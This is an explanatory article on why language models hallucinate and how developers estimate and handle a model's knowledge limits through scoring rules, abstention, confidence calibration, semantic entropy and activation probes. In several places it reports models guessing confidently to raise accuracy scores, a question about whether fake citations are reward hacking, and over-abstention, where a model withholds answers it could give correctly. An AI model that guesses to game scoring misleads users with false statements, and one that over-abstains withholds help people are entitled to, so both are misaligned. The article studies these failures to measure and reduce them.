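# Mitigating knowledge-boundary failures in language models with retrieval, abstention and calibrated confidence

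## What a language model knows and how its answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. In later training, often called post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant by giving it example answers to imitate, or by scoring its own answers and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. The prompt is the text that a user submits to the finished model.

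Without a search engine or other outside help, a model can draw only on its weights. These store many facts and lack many others, and the model generates text the same way in both cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

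A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word more narrowly, for confident errors only, so a wrong answer with an honest "I am not sure" attached would not count. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know the answer. Much of the literature calls this "refusal", but that word is better kept for declining requests on safety grounds.

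### Four types of knowledge

A single question is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). In that case, the model's weights contain the fact, but the model does not recall it when asked the second question.

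*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts by how well a model answers many phrasings of the same question. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the classification to four types. For a given fact, let Q be the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. Nobody can try them all, so let Q̂ be the subset that a tester tries. For a pair (q, a), let P be the probability that the model responds to question q with the right answer a. The tester credits the model with the answer if P is above a cut-off ε. Yin and colleagues set ε above 0.5, so a credited answer is more probable than all its rivals together.

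| Type (and the survey's name for it) | Condition | Example question | Behaviour wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known (prompt-agnostic known) | P > ε for all (q, a) in Q̂ | Is the earth flat? | Answer |
| Known but phrasing-dependent (prompt-sensitive known) | P > ε for some (q, a) in Q, and P < ε for some (q, a) in Q̂ | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Recall better |
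| Unknown to the model (model-specific unknown) | P < ε for all (q, a) in Q, and Q is not empty | Who won the 2024 US presidential election? (for a model whose training text ends before it) | Look it up, or abstain |
| Unknown to anyone (model-agnostic unknown) | Q = ∅ | When did Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars? | Ask what the user means, or abstain |

Because Q̂ is smaller than Q, one more paraphrase can overturn a verdict of "reliably known" or "unknown to the model". Yin and colleagues tested LLaMA2, a model from 2023, on a set of factual questions. It got about 24% right when asked one randomly chosen phrasing of each question. Its score rose to 50% when they counted any fact it produced under at least one of the available phrasings. Newer models store far more facts, but a gap between storage and recall remains. Calderon and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested had stored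 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark but could not recall 25–33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning.

The condition for "unknown to anyone" needs a charitable reading. The survey draws its facts from the set of things people know, so a fact that nobody can express in a question and answer should not be in that set. The example about Mars shows that the category is for questions that have no answer as asked, even though people know that Armstrong never went there. The survey puts ambiguous and controversial questions in the same category.

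The distinction affects what a system should do next, because a search will settle the election question but will never produce a date for the Mars landing. The survey's preprint, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), notes that methods for teaching abstention tend to treat both kinds of question alike, so users are told "I don't know" even when a good answer exists. It also acknowledges that the scheme doesn't formally define knowledge and generally assumes that models know nothing that people don't. The second assumption is now dated. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions that frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, while the study was under way. The assumption still does little harm for everyday factual questions.

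### Why pretraining leads to guessing

A model could in principle say that it doesn't know when a question falls outside its knowledge. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to do this to pretraining and to how developers score finished models.

Pretraining fits a model to the text it learns from. Models learn grammar and spelling because these follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so models can't learn them the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to training a program on photographs of pets. With enough examples, the program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to determine an animal's date of birth.

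To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a detour through a yes-or-no test. Half the items in the test are true statements, in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as a judge here: accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

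error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares two totals for the statements above the cut-off: the probability the model gives them and their actual share of the training distribution. Both corrections are small in the cases of interest. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better.

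The core of the proof starts with the case where many true statements fall below the cut-off because nothing in the training text distinguishes them from false ones. A well-fitted model must still give the region below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Almost all the statements in that region are errors, so most of the statements the model generates from it are errors too.

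For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate how much the training text leaves out with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that are one of a kind to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are the only sighting of their species, roughly one in five of the next sightings should be of a species not yet seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The model produces dates about as often as its training text does, and for these people each date has a one in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

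The full statement has some small print. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions that those examples answer exactly once, divided by N, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. For birthdays |E| is 364. Put in s = 0.20, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With only a million examples it drops to about 8%, so the round figure of 20% belongs to very large training sets. The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also construct a method with δ = 0 whose error rate is at most 364/365 of s, plus a small sampling term; the missing 365th is lucky guesses.

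The assumptions deserve as much attention as the result:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should push the rate up.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training text.
- Each question has one right answer, random and independent of all the others, and there is one way to write it.
- The model is calibrated in the sense that δ is small. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors at all, and the theorem is consistent with that: δ for such a model equals the share of questions that the training text answers, which reduces the bound to nothing.

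The result applies only to arbitrary facts, because it requires answers to be random and independent. Uzunoglu and colleagues contrast the publication year of a novel, which a model can learn only from text that states it, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which follows from a rule even if no document contains it. They also object to the assumption, in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's original 2024 version of the bound, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In chemistry or genetics, some unseen statements are far more plausible than others. When Uzunoglu and colleagues raised the share of facts that appeared only once in training sets for materials science and genomics, models correctly predicted more results that postdated their training. A developer who removes rare facts to reduce errors may therefore also make the model worse at predicting new results.

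Experiments add the most on the calibration condition. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They used 10,000 film records at a time and varied how often records repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. A slope of a half rather than one fits the inequality, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the once-seen share. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. The pressure towards errors is therefore real, and it weakens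 when a developer gives up the close fit to the training distribution. These experiments used small models and fine-tuning runs on controlled data. Nobody has measured the once-seen share in a frontier model's training text and checked it against that model's errors in this way.

Many hallucinations fall outside the bound. Country capitals appear so often that s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But the titles of books and articles also recur, in CVs, reference lists and web pages, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect model, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. The bound also doesn't cover phrasing-dependent facts such as the answer to the Boardwalk question, which was in the training text, because it concerns only answers that the text never gave.

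### Why scoring by accuracy keeps the guesses

The bound applies to a model at the end of pretraining. Later training can deliberately break the calibration condition and teach the model to abstain, and many techniques do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard evaluations work against these techniques. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

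Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice. Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers, at least one of them right. The answers' probabilities of being right then sum to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. For an unknown birthday, the expected gain from guessing is 1/365 of a point. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses scores about ten points and makes about 3,640 false statements, yet it ranks above a model that always abstains.

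Kalai and colleagues give a real example from 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

Developers use such scores to choose between datasets, training methods and finished models, so behavior that raises them tends to persist. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations that feature on influential leaderboards to see how common the incentive is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale assigns 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors, but 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, which is how a grader might classify "I don't know".

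Kalai and colleagues prove that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing over abstaining, but their account of what causes hallucination is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name two contributors, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that reward and how much would remain under a different one.

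### When an answer is worth the risk

The obvious correction, familiar from school examinations with negative marking, is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this exceeds zero, that is, when p + pL > L, or

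p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Under the accuracy rule, L = 0, so t is 0 and any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 0.5 when L = 1, 0.75 when L = 3, and 0.9 when L = 9.

An examiner can get the same behaviour by rewarding abstention instead of penalising wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then answering has the higher expected score when p > t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scheme with penalties, with L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues find the version with rewards easier to explain: if leaving a question blank earns 75% credit, it is best to answer only when more than 75% sure.

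The rule does not set L, which depends on how much an error harms the person asking. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. This ranking holds for any positive L, so a model that follows it still can't determine how confident it must be before answering. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric.

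### The measures, applied to 100 questions

The choice of measure can change which of two models scores better, as an invented example shows. Two models take the same 100-question test. They give identical answers to 60 questions, 50 right and 10 wrong. On the other 40, Model A guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong, while Model B abstains. Model A's totals are 60 right and 40 wrong, and Model B's are 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 abstentions.

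| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 60% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct | 100% | 20% |
| Net score (L = 1) | right − wrong | +20 | +40 |
| Score at L = 3 | right − 3 × wrong | −60 | +20 |
| Score at L = 9 | right − 9 × wrong | −300 | −40 |

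Model A is more accurate but does worse on every other measure. The break-even point is L = 1/3, where both models score about 47. It falls there because the models differ only in the 40 guesses, a quarter of which were right, and t is one quarter when L = 1/3. At L = 9, even Model B would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because its answers are right 83% of the time and the threshold is 90%.

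The definitions of hallucination rate and net score follow *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions. The paper's versions also allow for partly correct answers, which count as "not correct" in the hallucination rate but not as wrong. Other authors use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would give 40% for Model A and 10% for Model B, so the definition needs checking before figures are compared.

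Each of these measures is misleading on its own. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that answers only the question it is surest of, and gets it right, has an accuracy on attempted questions of 100%, which is why Yona and colleagues want that figure reported next to plain accuracy. Net score favors abstention in weak models. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a system that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested. Model B's caution also meant that it withheld ten right answers that Model A got by guessing. Abstaining on questions a model could have answered is a fault called over-abstention.

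On SimpleQA, the penalty reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini has a net score of −4.8 and o4-mini has −56.2. Both scores are below zero, so both models attempted more questions than they should have at L = 1.

The threshold rule needs an estimate of p for each answer. Whether a model's stated confidence can provide one depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of right answers at every level, so that 60% of answers given with 60% confidence are right. This is related to but separate from the δ in the bound above, which concerns the probabilities of whole statements rather than confidence in answers. Confidence discriminates if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than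 a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Yona and colleagues use a simple case to show the difference between calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Model A gives each of its 100 answers a confidence of 60%. Since 60 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence score doesn't help identify which answers to trust. The threshold rule can only let every answer through at L = 1 or block every answer at L = 3. The table compares this case with three others that use the same 100 answers.

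| Confidence that Model A states | Calibrated? | AUROC | Score at L = 3 if it answers only above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 83% on the 60 shared answers, 25% on the 40 guesses | Yes | 0.79 | +20 |
| 99% on the 60 shared answers, 90% on the 40 guesses | No | 0.79 | −60 |
| 100% on the 60 right answers, 0% on the 40 wrong ones | Yes | 1.00 | +60 |

With confidences of 83% and 25%, the rule makes Model A behave like Model B. Confidences of 99% and 90% rank the answers equally well, but the inflated numbers put every guess above the threshold. A developer who noticed this could fix it by rescaling the confidences, unless they were all the same.

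For a similar reason, calibration error can't replace a count of false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. If its answers were all right instead, it would have no hallucinations but the worst possible calibration error. Good discrimination is also rarer than good calibration. For realistic factual questions, the AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected from the literature mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

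## Finding out what a given model knows

The threshold rule compares t with p, the chance that an answer is right. When the correct answer to a question is known, a tester can measure p by asking the model the question many times and grading its answers. A deployed system has no answer key for its users' questions, so it must estimate p from other signals. Developers need both methods because they can check a signal only on questions with known answers.

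### Sorting a set of questions

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised a sorting procedure called SliCK that later studies have reused. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four solved examples in front. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which it draws words at random according to their probabilities. Their prompts varied the solved examples but not the question. To sort questions into the four knowledge types, a tester varies the wording as well:

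1. Write down the reference answer and its accepted variants. Set aside any question that has no answer as asked, because sampling can't distinguish "unknown to anyone" from "unknown to the model".
2. Write several phrasings that keep the meaning of the question.
3. Sample about ten answers to each phrasing, each in a fresh conversation and with search switched off.
4. Grade the answers. The share of right answers to a phrasing is the estimate of P.
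5. Compare each share with the cut-off ε. If every phrasing passes, the fact is reliably known. If only some pass, it is known but phrasing-dependent. If none pass, it is provisionally unknown to the model.

Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The district is in Belize and its capital is Punta Gorda, but the model sometimes answered Belmopan, the capital of Belize. The phrasings and counts below are invented.

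| Phrasing | Punta Gorda | Belmopan | Dangriga | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Which town is the capital of Toledo District in Belize? | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| From which town is Toledo District, Belize, administered? | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Toledo District capital? | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, two phrasings pass and two fail, so the fact is known but phrasing-dependent. Other reasonable choices would change that verdict. At a cut-off of 0.9, no phrasing passes and the fact counts as unknown. If a single right answer is enough, all four pass and it counts as reliably known. A tester who used only the two phrasings that mention Belize would also call it reliably known at the 0.5 cut-off. A grader that accepts only exact matches would cut the second phrasing's share of right answers from 0.8 to 0.4 if four of the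 eight read "Punta Gorda Town".

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers correctly. If the true probability of a right answer is 0.4, most of the answers will still be right in about 17% of ten-sample runs, compared with about 6% of 50-sample runs. Ten samples can also miss rare answers entirely. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from 60% of ten-sample runs.

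SliCK uses the lenient cut-off, so it labels a fact unknown only if all 170 answers are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked this label by fine-tuning the model and testing it again. The model's accuracy on the "unknown" test questions never rose above 3.2%, so few of them were facts it already knew. With fewer than ten prompts per question, the method labelled more answerable questions as unknown. Labelling the whole dataset required generating more than 15 million answers.

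The procedure remains in use. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) ran it with 20 prompts and found that the model's greedy answer was right under every prompt for 46.6% of facts and under only some prompts for 32.4%. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) used a simpler version that sorted facts by whether the model got them right always, sometimes or never.

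### Signals for a question without an answer key

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The system multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or word fragments). To avoid penalising long answers, it can then take the nth root for an answer of n tokens. A well-known fact can get a low score because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Punta Gorda" and "It's Punta Gorda Town", divide the probability between them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and the signal does well on them. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) measured AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.90 for six models on about 1,270 questions.

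Agreement between samples requires nothing but text. The system asks the same question perhaps ten times and takes the share of answers that fall in the largest group. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers instead of the largest group alone. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made it a standard method. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

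semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same and 2.3 when ten answers all differ. The first phrasing of the Toledo question, with answers split 3, 6 and 1, gives 0.90. The second, split 8 to 2, gives 0.50. The fourth gives only 0.33, even though nine of its ten answers are wrong, because entropy measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are right.

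Measuring semantic entropy requires generating about ten extra answers and comparing their meanings. Developers can avoid most of this work by training a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal state. Semantic entropy also works less well as answers get longer. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that it ignores both how far apart two groups of answers are in meaning and how much the answers vary within a group.

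A developer can also ask the model whether it knows. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). For P(True), the developer shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", the developer trains a model to predict from the question alone how often its sampled answers will be right. The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works without access to probabilities.

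Results for self-evaluation vary widely:

- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 for Qwen2-7B on three standard question sets, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. On those questions the model confidently repeats the misconception and then confirms it.
- With the very small Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) measured 0.52 for P(True), 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.77 for semantic entropy on one benchmark. On another, all three were close to chance.
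- *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 33 frontier models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It discriminated best on applied professional knowledge and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 on formal reasoning, with an interval wide enough to include chance.
- *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) found stated confidence informative in some current models and close to useless in others, such as GPT-5.4 nano at 0.57.

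A developer therefore has to test self-evaluation on the particular model and subject before relying on it.

The last signal comes from the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it computes a token. A developer records the activations for a few thousand answers already graded right or wrong, then trains a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict the grade. Running the probe takes almost no time, but training it requires graded answers and access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't offer. Probes also tend to be less accurate on topics missing from their training data.

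### Errors that repeat

All of these signals have trouble detecting errors that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. They measured how well each signal separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

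| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Text | Ten or more answers, plus comparisons | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | Activations, graded answers | Almost none | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
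| Probe, tested on the other question set | Activations, graded answers | Almost none | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| First probe plus a probe on a second model | Activations of both models, graded answers | One pass through the second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary between samples but the worst at detecting errors the model repeats. Repeated errors have almost no entropy by definition, while right answers sometimes vary a little, so the score can even rank the errors as safer. Using a larger model doesn't solve this problem. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as size increased, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

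*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why even probes struggle. Llama-3-8B may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. The same association produces the right answer to the question of where Obama studied. To find errors of this type, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's output changed. Standard detection methods reached AUROCs of only 0.48–0.69 for errors that depended strongly on the name, compared with 0.86–0.93 for errors with little connection to it. The activations thus mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, so a strong but irrelevant association produces activations much like those for a fact.

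Errors from such associations made up 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors overall. Among the most popular subjects, their share was about 29%, since they accounted for 14% of all answers and other errors for 34%. Users tend to ask about well-known people and places, so a test of obscure facts will overstate how well a detector works in practice.

A second model helps because different models rarely repeat the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The idea of using one model to check another goes back at least to *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024). In its cooperative version, other models review a proposed answer and a judge model decides whether to accept it. In the competitive version, other models write passages in support of rival answers, and the system abstains if the first model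 changes its answer in most cases. These methods beat 11 older ones in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. They need only the models' text output, but each question takes several model calls.

Tan and colleagues instead feed the first model's answer to a second model and train a probe on the second model's activations. For science questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the first model and Llama-3.1-70B as the second, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.88. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped slightly.

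Combining signals from a single model takes less compute than using several models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a probe on four small models. On trivia questions, entropy was better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81) and the probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). Many of Qwen's wrong answers had zero entropy, but the probe still gave them varying scores. A simple regression on both scores usually did better than either alone. The gain was clearest under strict error limits. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could keep errors below 15% of the answers given only by abstaining on almost everything. The main exception was the hardest medical question set, where the probe was poorly calibrated. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combined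 token probabilities with semantic entropy and still found consistently confident errors hard to detect.

### Discrimination as the bottleneck

Yona and colleagues conclude from results like these that models cannot reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. They argue that developers have reduced errors mainly by storing more facts in models, and much less by improving models' ability to identify which facts are missing. They collected AUROCs of 0.70–0.85, including an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 model-task combinations in the 2024 *Nature* paper, and 0.68–0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

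Yona and colleagues use a simulation to show how many right answers a system withholds when it reduces errors at different AUROC values. Of the 25,000 simulated answers, 75% are right. Each right answer gets a confidence score drawn from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans towards 1, and each wrong answer gets one from a Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards 0. The scores are then rescaled until calibration is nearly perfect, and the AUROC is 0.71. As the system raises its threshold for answering, it withholds right answers along with wrong ones, and by the time errors have fallen from 25% to 5%, it has withheld 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 that share is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

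The 5% in this calculation is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. At that point the system gives about 9,000 right answers and 1,250 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers users see are wrong. To reduce that figure to 5% with the same two distributions, the system would have to withhold about 97% of the right answers.

The exact losses depend on the shape of the distributions as well as the AUROC. In the medical benchmark, Solar Decide had an AUROC of 0.81 and Kev 4B had 0.78. But among answers with at least 90% confidence, Solar Decide got 10.8% wrong and Kev 4B got 3.0% wrong, although Kev 4B was that confident on only 199 questions and Solar Decide on 1,017. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors and right answers instead of reporting a single AUROC.

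Their range also needs a qualification, because the 2026 values of 0.90 and above come from medical multiple choice and from standard test sets covering school science, common sense and claim checking. Yona and colleagues are concerned with rare facts that the model must produce unaided, with no options to compare and many more ways to be wrong. For these facts, no value in the recent comparisons is close to 0.95 once repeated errors are included.

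Yona and colleagues also cite less direct evidence. Researchers have trained models to confess when they break rules, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations, which would make sense if the model had no internal record of the error. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most frontier models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more careful ones declined many questions they could have answered correctly. Developers' incentives could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that models can't get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues call their claim a conjecture. As an alternative, they propose faithful uncertainty, in which the wording of an answer matches the model's internal confidence.

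### Whether models hold more than these signals show

The opposing view is that the information exists inside the model and current methods fail to extract it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, K is the share of all pairs of a right answer and a plausible wrong one in which the right answer gets the higher score. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

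"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. K measures how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. A probe trained on the model's hidden states gave a higher K than token probability or P(True) in every setting, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but 14% for Llama 3 8B.

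One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) scored "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally at 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, yet Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of the questions in the study, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A sorting procedure based on sampling would label these facts "unknown to the model".

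This result doesn't contradict Yona and colleagues as directly as it seems. K compares answers to the same question, while deciding when to abstain requires scores that are comparable across questions. In the Volvo example, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "Volvo" at 0.08. These were the two best answers available, but a system that answered only above 0.5 would have abstained. A probe could have a perfect K on every question and still be a poor guide to when to answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in reasoning tasks. Early in the reasoning, activations added little across questions after accounting for question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

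Researchers also disagree about how much of the hidden knowledge is really hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89 without a probe. This difference ranked the conclusions well but always favored "yes", so moving one threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

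A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change that order. The two studies also tested different abilities. Villuri and colleagues tested logical inference, while *Inside-Out* tested recall of rare facts. Villuri and colleagues' other warning is more relevant. When models wrote their conclusions freely, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. *Inside-Out* is probably less affected by this problem, since its answers are short names, but it didn't test a baseline that used such features.

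Two more studies find useful information in activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated probabilities distorted. This shows a weakness of stated confidence, but output probabilities might have done as well as the probes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that activations predicted which errors a model could correct on a second attempt, while the observable signals, including output probabilities, did little better than chance.

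An experiment to decide between the two views would test a frontier model on rare facts, with the probe trained on different topics from those in the test. It would measure AUROC across questions, report repeated errors separately, and compare the probe with output probabilities, visible features of the answer and question difficulty. An AUROC of 0.95 under these conditions would refute the conjecture that models lack the necessary discrimination. So would a model that answered most questions and still made few errors, which makes Gemini 4's low hallucination rate worth examining. If better probes reach only about 0.85 and only adding a second model's activations improves on that, the first model probably doesn't contain the information.

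## Helping a model recall what it has already learned

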